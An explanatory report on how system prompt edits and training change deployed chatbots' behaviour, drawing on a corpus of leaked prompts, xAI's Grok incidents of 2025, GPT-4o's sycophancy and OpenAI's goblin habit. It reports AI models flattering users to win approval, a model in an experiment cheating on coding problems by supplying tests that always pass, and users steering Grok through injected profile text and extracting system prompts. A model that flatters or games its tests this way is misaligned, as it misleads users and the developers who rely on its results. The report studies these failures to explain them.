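# How small system prompt edits change the character of deployed AI models

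## What a system prompt is and what real ones contain

A system prompt is the standing text that a deployed language model receives before a user writes anything. It usually gives the model a name and a role, describes the tools it can use (such as web search or a program that runs code), and sets rules on tone, formatting and refusals. Most users never see it. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) points out that this text is the main means of control for teams that build products on a language model. These teams write it largely in ordinary prose, so anyone with access to the file can change how the product behaves by editing a sentence.

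### The layers behind a reply

Four layers shape what a model writes back: its training, the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's latest message.

The model developer is the company that makes and trains the model. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text. Some developers write down the behaviour they want. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains its models to follow a rulebook called the Model Spec.

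The operator, meaning whoever sets the model up for a particular product, writes the system prompt. The operator could be a bank or a furniture shop; for ChatGPT and the Claude app, it is the model developer. The conversation history grows as the user and model take turns, and the user writes the latest message. Products also add other text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory and custom instructions among the product features that matter alongside the model. Anthropic sometimes appends automatic reminders to a user's message in long conversations.

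The model receives the system prompt, the conversation history and the new message as one long sequence, and computes each word of its reply from all of it. Changing the model's weights requires training, but editing the system prompt changes only this input, so an operator sees the effect in the next conversation and can undo the edit just as fast.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that gives the prompt in English, has entries for the same model dated 30 October and 9 November 2026. The later entry updates, among other things, the list of available Claude models. Developers also edit system prompts to correct a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely fixed the problem. Those updates do not apply to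 the API, the interface through which other companies build on Claude, so operators there have to write their own fixes.

Instructions from different layers can conflict. OpenAI handles this with the Chain of Command, which gives every instruction a level of authority. Hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone build a bomb, apply whatever an operator or user writes. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. OpenAI wants tone and style to adapt to implicit cues, but truthfulness and objectivity to change only on an explicit instruction, so a request for a breezier voice should not change the facts. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully meet its Model Spec.

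### Direct effects, spillover and character

A model's persona is the character it presents in a given context: its voice, attitudes and ways of acting. The default assistant persona is the one a trained model shows when no instruction specifies another. An instruction's direct effect is the change it causes in the behaviour it specifies, and spillover is any change it causes in other behaviour.

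In an invented example, a hardware shop runs a chat assistant on a 600-word system prompt. Customers complain that the answers are too long, so the operator adds three words: "Keep answers brief." The direct effect is that the average answer drops from 120 words to 50. The spillover is that the assistant also drops safety warnings, which nobody asked it to do, because warnings take up words. Before the edit, it told customers who asked for a drain cleaner never to mix it with bleach. Now it gives them only a product name and a price.

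Suppose the shop then looks through a few thousand conversations and finds that the assistant has also stopped asking what the job is and no longer apologises when an item is out of stock. This is a character shift because several traits have changed together. The number of conversations matters because a model's wording is partly random. The same prompt and question can produce a friendly reply one time and a curt one the next, so a single odd reply is weak evidence that the assistant's character has changed.

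The size of a prompt edit doesn't determine how much the model's character shifts. An edit is small when it changes few of the prompt's words, and the shop changed about half a percent of them. We call a shift large when it affects many traits and shows up across many conversations. An operator can rewrite pages of tool instructions with little effect on the shop assistant's character, or change it substantially by adding three words.

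Whether a change counts as spillover depends on the wording of the edit. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic added a passage asking for focused, concise answers when it released Claude Fable 5.1. The passage includes the clause "Disclaimers and caveats are brief", so shorter caveats from Claude are a direct effect, whereas the shop's missing warnings were spillover. The whole passage is 43 words, which would be about 1.3% of the Opus 5 prompt of July 2026, based on the 3,227-word length Copes gives in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*.

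### Inside one published prompt

The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 shows how many unrelated topics a chat prompt has to cover. It opens with product information, including where to send people who have questions about their account. A long block on refusals follows, with detailed child-safety rules and limits on weapons information. The prompt also has instructions for financial questions and children's medicine doses, then blocks on mental health, political even-handedness, abusive users and the date the model's knowledge ends.

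In the lines that most obviously shape character, Anthropic asks Claude to be warm, to ask no more than one question per reply, to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly", and not to swear unless the user asks it to or swears a lot. Some lines that Anthropic wrote for other purposes could affect character too. For example, in the block on refusals, Anthropic advises Claude to give shorter replies when a conversation "feels risky or off".

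*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) argues that a system prompt can often serve as a list of what the model did before its developer told it to stop, much as a warning sign suggests that somebody once did the foolish thing it warns against. OpenAI's instructions for Codex, its coding tool, are a good example. Willison quotes a line that forbids GPT-5.5 to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

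Outside events can also prompt edits. The Fable 5.1 prompt gained a long section against reproducing song lyrics within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence. The same revision dropped rules that had discouraged Claude from thanking people for reaching out and from inviting them to keep talking, according to an automated summary that Willison publishes. A tester who reads only the new version of a prompt will miss deletions like these.

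### What 407 prompts contain

The broadest count so far comes from Patsakis and colleagues, who merged four community collections of system prompts between 17 June and 11 July 2026. After removing material such as licence files and bare tool definitions, they had 407 files from 62 vendors. Most are leaks that users obtained by getting the model to reveal its prompt or by piecing the text together. Only 31 are official publications, all from Anthropic.

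The same prompt can appear in more than one collection. To find duplicates, the researchers broke each file into overlapping runs of five words and compared files from the same vendor. Two files counted as near-duplicates if they shared at least 85% of the distinct runs found in either, unless the file names showed they belonged to different models. This grouped 66 files into 29 clusters and left 370 effectively unique documents. The main counts still include the duplicates.

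They then split every prompt into paragraph-like blocks, and a simple program assigned each block to one category based on its vocabulary. To check the program, they compared its labels with reference labels for six blocks from each category. Precision here means the share of blocks assigned to a category that belonged there.

| Category | Share of words | Precision in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% | 4 of 6 |
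| Formatting and style | 12.4% | 4 of 6 |
| Memory and context | 7.4% | 5 of 6 |
| Safety policy | 5.4% | 4 of 6 |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% | 5 of 6 |
| Legal and intellectual property | 2.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Defence against injected instructions | 0.2% | 5 of 6 |
| Other | 11.7% | 2 of 6 |

Overall, the program labeled 35 of 48 blocks correctly, or 73%. The categories differ greatly in size, so the share of words labeled correctly may not be 73%. The reference labels also came from automated scoring, with no independent human coder. If a third of the words in the tool category really were misplaced, about 39% of all words would remain in it, plus any tool text the program had put in other categories. Tool text would probably still be the largest category, so the ranking looks more reliable than the percentages.

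The program assigned each block entirely to its dominant category, so a sentence about warmth inside a paragraph about bullet points counts as formatting. This report defines persona more broadly, to include voice and attitude. Under that definition, some of the 12.4% for formatting and style belongs with the 2.9% for persona, but nobody has measured how much.

Prompt content also varies by type of product. Prompts for coding agents and autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with tools over many steps, were more than 80% tool text. Patsakis and colleagues also labelled each file by hand for its general stance. They classed 152 of 155 chat prompts as stressing caution or truth-seeking, and every coding-agent prompt as purely operational. Instructions about character appear mostly in chat prompts.

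Forceful language follows the same pattern as the word counts. Of 4,725 lines with markers such as NEVER or CRITICAL, 639 concerned tool use, 111 identity or persona, and only 56 harmful content. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a leaked prompt resembles a configuration file more than a statement of values. This describes the text well, but operators can learn little from it about which words most affect behaviour, and the researchers note that a single sentence can be decisive. They did not run any models, so their study does not show whether differences between prompts change what a product does.

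The researchers found both requests for concise answers and requests for long or thorough ones in 286 of the 407 files. These may apply to different situations, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But an operator who adds "be brief" to such a file reinforces one of two existing requests, so the edit may have a different effect than it would in an empty prompt.

The figures may also soon be outdated. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, attributes the cut to the company's newest models, which work better with shorter prompts and fewer examples.

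### How much changes between versions

Prompts change a good deal from one release to the next. Patsakis and colleagues measured turnover, the number of words added plus the number removed, so a replaced word counts twice. Across twelve dated official prompts for Claude's Sonnet models, turnover between consecutive prompts averaged 1,319 words, with a net gain of 362, or roughly 840 words added and 480 removed. Turnover was similar for the larger Opus models' official prompts, at 1,424 words.

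These are heavy revisions for prompts only a few thousand words long, and many of them arrived with a new model. When Claude's manner changes after such a release, a user cannot tell whether the prompt or the training caused the change. Edits made while the model stays the same are far more informative. Anthropic updated the prompt for Opus 4 twice without a new version number, and Willison keeps a public archive where anyone can compare the texts word by word.

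A chain of leaked Claude prompts covering a similar period showed a turnover of 15,049 words per step, more than ten times the figure for the official prompts. Much of that probably reflects differences in what each leaker captured, and the researchers warn against treating a series of leaks as a production history.

### Published prompts against leaked ones

Patsakis and colleagues could compare the official prompt with a leaked one for five Claude models. The official prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy made up 34.5% of the official prompts and 8.9% of the leaked ones, while text about tools made up 17.1% and 57.2%, respectively.

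The leaked files contain more safety text than the published ones, along with a much larger amount of text about tools. Safety policy takes up a third of 3,080 words in the published text, or a little over 1,000 words, and 8.9% of 20,215 words in the leaked text, or about 1,800. These figures don't suggest that a company is publishing safety rules and quietly running on something else. In four of the five pairs, between 76% and 94% of the five-word runs in the official text also appeared word for word in the leaked file. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 38%.

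Anthropic says that its *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search switched off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published prompt doesn't mention, the model described further blocks of text that the product adds depending on which features are in use. A model's account of its own prompt is not strong evidence by itself, but this one fits both Anthropic's statement and the leaked files. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that a similar request produced the names of 23 tools, including a weather service and a recipe display.

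The overlap with official text is good evidence that people who extract Claude's prompts recover real material. It doesn't show that the other 17,000 words are real, since they have no official counterpart to check against, and it isn't evidence about leaks from companies that publish no prompts. Agreement between collections helps somewhat. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of leaked prompts, compared texts for the same product across several collections and found high overlap, though the collections may agree because they took the file from the same leak. In the 407-file corpus, 341 files had no duplicate in another collection.

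Readers can learn from a leaked prompt what kinds of instructions a product probably carried at some point and how its writers organised them. But the text may be incomplete or no longer in use, and it may describe tools that were switched off for most users. Leaks also over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract, a bias that *AISPA* acknowledges in its own data. Only tests of the model can establish whether it obeys the instructions in its prompt.

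### Who publishes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined nine large developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It credited two, Anthropic and xAI, with publishing the system prompts of their deployed models. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Both lists have exceptions. Anthropic publishes core prompts for the Claude apps and dates each change, but Willison notes that it doesn't do this for Claude Code or Cowork, its agent for office work. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's prompt private but publishes the Codex instructions. Microsoft, which the index does not cover, publishes template prompts for customers of its Azure cloud service. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, used these templates as an official source. They are Microsoft's recommendations, however,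 and may differ from the prompts it uses itself.

xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, began publishing its prompts after two incidents in 2025, and the practice appears to have lapsed. In September 2026 the GitHub page of xAI showed that the company had last updated its prompt repository on 18 November 2025. Even while xAI was updating it, the repository was an imperfect guide to the live product. In July 2025 the company blamed a burst of antisemitic replies partly on a specific line in Grok's system prompt, and Willison could not find that line anywhere in the published history.

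## How edits to Grok's prompt changed its behaviour in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can talk to it privately in an app or tag @grok in a post on the social network X to get a public reply. The model bases each public reply on its system prompt, the post and the surrounding thread, so X users write much of the text that shapes the reply. Changes to Grok's instructions made news in February, May and July 2025, and xAI gave some explanation each time.

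### February: sources about Musk and Trump

Shortly after xAI released Grok 3, the model named Elon Musk and Donald Trump when users asked who spread the most misinformation on X. On 23 February, users reported a new line in its prompt, "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI confirmed the reversal on the day of the first reports but did not say how long the line had been live.

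This was a direct effect, since the line named the behaviour that changed. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that by 13 April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 were answering that the biggest spreader of misinformation was difficult to identify, even when the reporter rephrased the question. xAI said that the prompt had not changed. If that is true, something else, perhaps further training, had produced much the same behaviour as the deleted line.

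### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt of the X bot. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, regardless of what people asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists affected questions about a wrestling match, a baseball player's salary and the number of times HBO had renamed its streaming service. When users complained that it was off topic, Grok apologised and then returned to South Africa. Apologising did not change the system prompt, which the model receives again with every message.

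The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI took more than a day to comment. It then said that the edit had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", that this violated its policies, and that whoever made the edit had got around its review process. xAI did not quote the edit, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok was instructed to raise the subject everywhere (a direct effect), or was instructed what to say about South Africa and applied this far too widely (spillover).

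A day later Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this may have been a side effect of the edit, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. The evidence for that wording is weak, because it comes from Grok's own description of its prompt. Another possible cause is the ordinary prompt, which xAI published that week and which described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. But that line can't be the whole cause, because by 21 May Grok was again using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about the Holocaust, apparently with the line still in place.

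xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and it would staff a team around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

### July: sixteen hours on X

In June, after Grok said that right-wing political violence in the United States was deadlier than left-wing violence, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On 6 July xAI added lines to the X bot's public prompt, including instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from claims that are "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated".

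A second change followed at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025. In a statement on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to "an upstream code path", part of the software that prepares text for the model. The update started adding eleven instructions that xAI had retired.

On Tuesday the bot praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" after a video-game character, and used an antisemitic catchphrase about a Jewish surname. Jewish Insider reports that it also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. xAI noticed the posts in the morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 pm, about 16 hours after the update. The company reported that no other service using a Grok model was affected.

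xAI then looked for the lines responsible with ablations, which means removing one part of a prompt while keeping everything else fixed, and comparing the replies. It named three, which told Grok to:

- "tell it like it is", without fear of offending "people who are politically correct";
- work out the "tone, context and language of the post" and mirror them in its answer;
- write "just like a human", be engaging, and leave out information already in the post.

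xAI was clearest about the instruction to reflect the tone of the post. It made the bot put consistency with earlier posts in the thread, "including any unsavory posts", ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. In a polite thread the same instruction would produce a polite reply, which is presumably why somebody once wrote it.

The instruction to be engaging and human gave Grok a goal that could conflict with its values. According to xAI, Grok sometimes set those values aside and offered unethical or controversial opinions to keep the user engaged. xAI did not say what the line about offending people contributed on its own, but Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, wrote in an August letter to members of Congress that this line and the mirroring line together led the bot to "prioritize engagement over responsible behavior". One plausible reading is that the other lines gave Grok a reason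 to offer such opinions and the permission to offend removed a reason to withhold them.

One thread shows how the prompt lines could combine. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a post in which Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right network Gab, celebrated Grok's new manner. In the comments, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok named Hitler. A bot told to reflect the tone of a post would take on the hostility already in the question, and if it were also told not to repeat the post's content, it would have to add something of its own. Grok's answer then became part of the thread it read before its next reply. xAI described the same build-up, writing that the lines made Grok reinforce leanings that users had triggered earlier, including hate speech.

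Mirroring doesn't explain everything. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting. In NPR's account of the exchange about the surname, Grok made the insinuation before users asked what it meant.

The eleven instructions also included "You are maximally based". "Based" is internet slang, common on the far right, for someone who states unpopular opinions without apology. xAI did not include this line among the instructions it blamed, although many readers would pick it as the most dangerous in the set because a model can infer a whole character from one such label.

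### Two explanations for July

Most early coverage, including NPR's, blamed the line about politically incorrect claims in the public prompt. Willison guessed the same before xAI released its statement. xAI blamed the retired instructions instead.

| | The public lines | The retired instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Who blamed them | NPR, and Willison at first | xAI |
| What they told Grok | Make politically incorrect claims if well substantiated; assume media viewpoints are biased | Tell it like it is, reflect the tone of the post, be engaging |
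| When they went live | Sunday 6 July | Monday 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific time |
| Could outsiders read them at the time? | Yes | No |
| Main point in favour | Offensive answers had begun by Sunday evening | The worst posts came on Tuesday |
| Main difficulty | The permission returned without a comparable outburst | They cannot explain answers from before Monday night |

The timing suggests that xAI's account is incomplete. By 8:26 am Indian time on 7 July, Amin (2025) had reported, in *Did You Try 'Improved' Grok?*, an answer in which Grok blamed "Jewish execs". That was Sunday evening in California, about 27 hours before the update that xAI blames. The public edit was made that same Sunday, so the answer may predate both changes. Grok's training, its search results or some earlier instruction could already have inclined it towards such answers.

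Grok 4 can be used to check the press explanation. xAI removed the permission from the X bot's prompt on Tuesday 8 July, and launched Grok 4 the next evening with a similar permission in its prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) documents strange behaviour in the new model, but nothing like Tuesday's posts, so the permission was probably not enough to cause them by itself. The comparison is loose, because Grok 4 was a different model and people were mostly testing it in private chats, where it had no hostile thread to read.

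Reports disagree about whether xAI kept the permission. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says xAI appeared to have removed it from Grok 4's prompt in the mid-July update. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* says it was still on GitHub after that update, and *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* says xAI removed it briefly and then restored it. All three could be right, because xAI kept separate prompts for the chat model and the X bot. If the permission did return to the X bot, that is a better comparison than the launch of Grok 4, because the bot was again answering in public threads. The retired instructions were gone by then and no similar outburst followed, which favours xAI's account. But xAI had also added monitoring and changed other lines in the meantime.

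The New York Times ran the closest thing to an independent test. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published on different dates. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been. By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, while answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version of Grok that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

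So the public edits changed Grok's politics, including on questions they never mentioned. But the test could not establish what caused the antisemitic posts. It used single survey questions, whereas the bot had been replying to hostile threads, and it used published prompts, which never contained the three lines.

Some observers doubted that any prompt could have done this alone. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a prompt tweak can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so even if the edit did unlock the behaviour, xAI's approach to safety must have been looser. Cheddar's *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reported that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought it likely that xAI had quietly switched the bot to Grok 4. In the letter, Lim denies any change to the model's parameters,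 training data or fine-tuning and calls the episode "a bug, plain and simple". This denial contradicts Ringer's suggestion but doesn't address Bicking's argument, since a few careless sentences could still push an unchanged model much further than they would push another.

The most likely account combines the two explanations. Grok already gave some offensive answers on Sunday, perhaps partly because of the public prompt lines, and the retired instructions then made its answers far worse when it replied to hostile threads.

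### What nobody outside xAI can check

xAI published no data from its ablations. Outsiders don't know how many replies it generated with each version of the prompt, which threads it used, how it judged the replies, or how much the bad ones declined when it removed a given line. Nor do they know whether the lines from Sunday were still in the prompt during these tests. That matters because removing one line at a time can mislead when several lines act together.

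Members of Congress asked xAI whether its checks before the May and July updates had shown any sign of antisemitism (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*). Replying to a different group of lawmakers, Lim wrote that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update, but the passages of the letter quoted by Jewish Insider include no results.

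xAI's statement does describe its normal procedure, which includes testing the bot's system prompt against the range of personas found on X. If the upstream code added the retired lines after that stage, the testers would have approved a different text from the one the model received. The controls promised in May had a similar gap. A rule that nobody may edit the prompt without review does little against software that adds text to it, and public readers of the repository could not object to lines that were never there. Willison urged xAI to have the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, instead of by hand.

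### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

When users asked for its view on a contested subject, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts first. No instruction in its published prompt accounted for this problem. When one user asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the model's log showed a search limited to Musk's account. A question about the best type of mango led to no such search. Willison's explanation is that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his views as a guide to its own. Rewording the question to ask whom "one" should support led the model to consult a range of sources and set out arguments on both sides.

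On 15 July xAI confirmed most of this. It said Grok 4 had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and had then looked for what the company or Musk might have said. Willison found the new line in the repository. It requires Grok's answers to come from its "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". The Decoder reported that by 13 July xAI had already added a note to an earlier version of the prompt saying it was working on a fix to the model itself.

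The same update addressed how Grok 4 answered questions about its surname. It has none, so when users asked, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's posts, and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and later extended it to cover cases where the user asks for such a search. The retired prompt lines still had effects after they were deleted, because the next model could find the posts they had helped produce.

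### Incidents since then

In November 2025 the X bot began to flatter Musk absurdly, for instance rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. When The Verge asked the private chatbot to make the same comparison, it said that James has the better physique (*Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*). The cause of the flattery remains unknown. xAI had updated the published prompts three days earlier, but the additions told Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning users who steer a model into embarrassing answers, but The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler-loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* reports that many of the questions were open-ended.

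Two failures in August 2026 had other explanations. Users got Grok to post offensive messages by exploiting the text of their own X profiles, IBTimes UK reported. In December 2024, a security researcher had found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, and Willison had passed on a warning about this kind of attack. Also in August 2026, some users received strings of unrelated words, which the company attributed to a "generation glitch", according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026).

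As of December 2026, xAI does not appear to have blamed any 2026 incident on a prompt edit. Its public repository has been idle since November 2025, so outsiders would have had little chance of spotting such an edit.

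## Telling the effect of a prompt from the effect of training

Even outsiders who have both versions of a prompt can mistake the cause of a change in behaviour, because a new prompt is often released with a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three cases where people noticed strange behaviour and a suspicious line in a prompt. Training was the main cause in two of them.

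### GPT-4o and the "vibe" line

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking for feedback on an outline and being told that the material was "absolutely pivotal". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

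Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found a fix. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted both versions of the prompt, and *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares them. The earlier version included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new version told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

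The evidence that the "vibe" line had caused the flattery looked strong. The line could plausibly have that effect, an employee had blamed the prompt, and OpenAI removed the line just as it announced a fix. (xAI later blamed a similar instruction for Grok's posts in July.) OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and did not mention the line. In *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, Willison decided "in the absence of a denial" to believe that removing it had been part of the fix.

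Willison later added a note to the comparison saying OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase wasn't the cause, and that the prompt edit was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI's denial is second-hand, since neither of its two statements mentions the phrase, but it fits the detailed account in which the company blames training.

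The comparison misled people partly because it covered the wrong dates. It showed what OpenAI changed to reduce the flattery, but people needed the prompt from before 24 April to learn whether an earlier edit had caused it. A fix can also work without removing the cause. An instruction against flattery might make the new model flatter people less, regardless of why it had started doing so.

This evidence doesn't rule out that the prompt line contributed. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that OpenAI had updated both the weights and the system prompt. If training made the new model more sycophantic, it might also take "match the user's vibe" further than its predecessor did, even if the wording stayed the same.

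OpenAI's explanation centres on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal could reward agreeing with users, because they sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish how much each change contributed.

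Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a candidate model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test to compare results, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation. The company launched the model because users had reacted well, and later called this "the wrong call".

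The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data OpenAI had just used as a reward. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let personality problems block a launch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that instructing a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid noticeable sycophancy. If so, a prompt fix could look more successful than it is.

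### Where the goblins came from

After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time the investigation led to a system prompt.

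ChatGPT let users choose a personality. The prompt for one of them, called Nerdy, included "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." It also instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. The part of the prompt that OpenAI has published doesn't mention goblins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

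The prompt was only partly to blame. A third of the mentions came from conversations without it, and mentions had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying the habit.

OpenAI used Codex to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A signal unaffected by those words would have done so in roughly half. OpenAI did not say how much higher the scores were, but even a small difference can add up over a long training run.

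The audit explained the goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt, but not those without it. So OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. As an invented example, if mentions rose from 10 to 50 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might rise from 0.2 to 1 without it, which is also a fivefold increase.

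OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. However, the same weights produce a model's answers under every prompt, so a habit learned under one prompt can appear under others. The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Developers often take these samples from earlier models, so goblins in one model's answers can become training material for the next. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics.

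Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread on small open models. They fine-tuned each model on answers that mentioned a goblin, always under the same system prompt, and then counted how often it mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. Qwen3-4B, when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others. When they trained it under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt instead, the gap between the training prompt and the others was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit appeared mostly under the training prompt.

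Their explanation is that a bland prompt brings out something close to the default assistant persona, which influences the model's behaviour under every other prompt, so training under a bland prompt changes behaviour under the others too. A nerdy mentor persona is far enough from the default that a change trained under it spreads less. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, habits learned under prompts further from the default did tend to stay more contained, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B.

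On this evidence, OpenAI's goblins should mostly have appeared only under the Nerdy prompt. But these goblin experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a model learned to cheat on coding problems by supplying its own test that always passed. It cheated 49.8% of the time under the prompt used in training, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. A habit learned from rewards can therefore spread widely to other prompts, although whimsy learned under a nerdy prompt may not spread in the same way as cheating learned under a programmer's prompt. The reuse of old answers could also have spread the goblins beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI has not published how much each route contributed.

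OpenAI retired the Nerdy option in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI added the line telling Codex not to mention goblins because this was quicker than training the habit out. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the line appeared twice in the published instructions but could not explain why it mattered so much. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published its explanation, along with a command that starts Codex without the line, so any user could compare its behavior with and without it.

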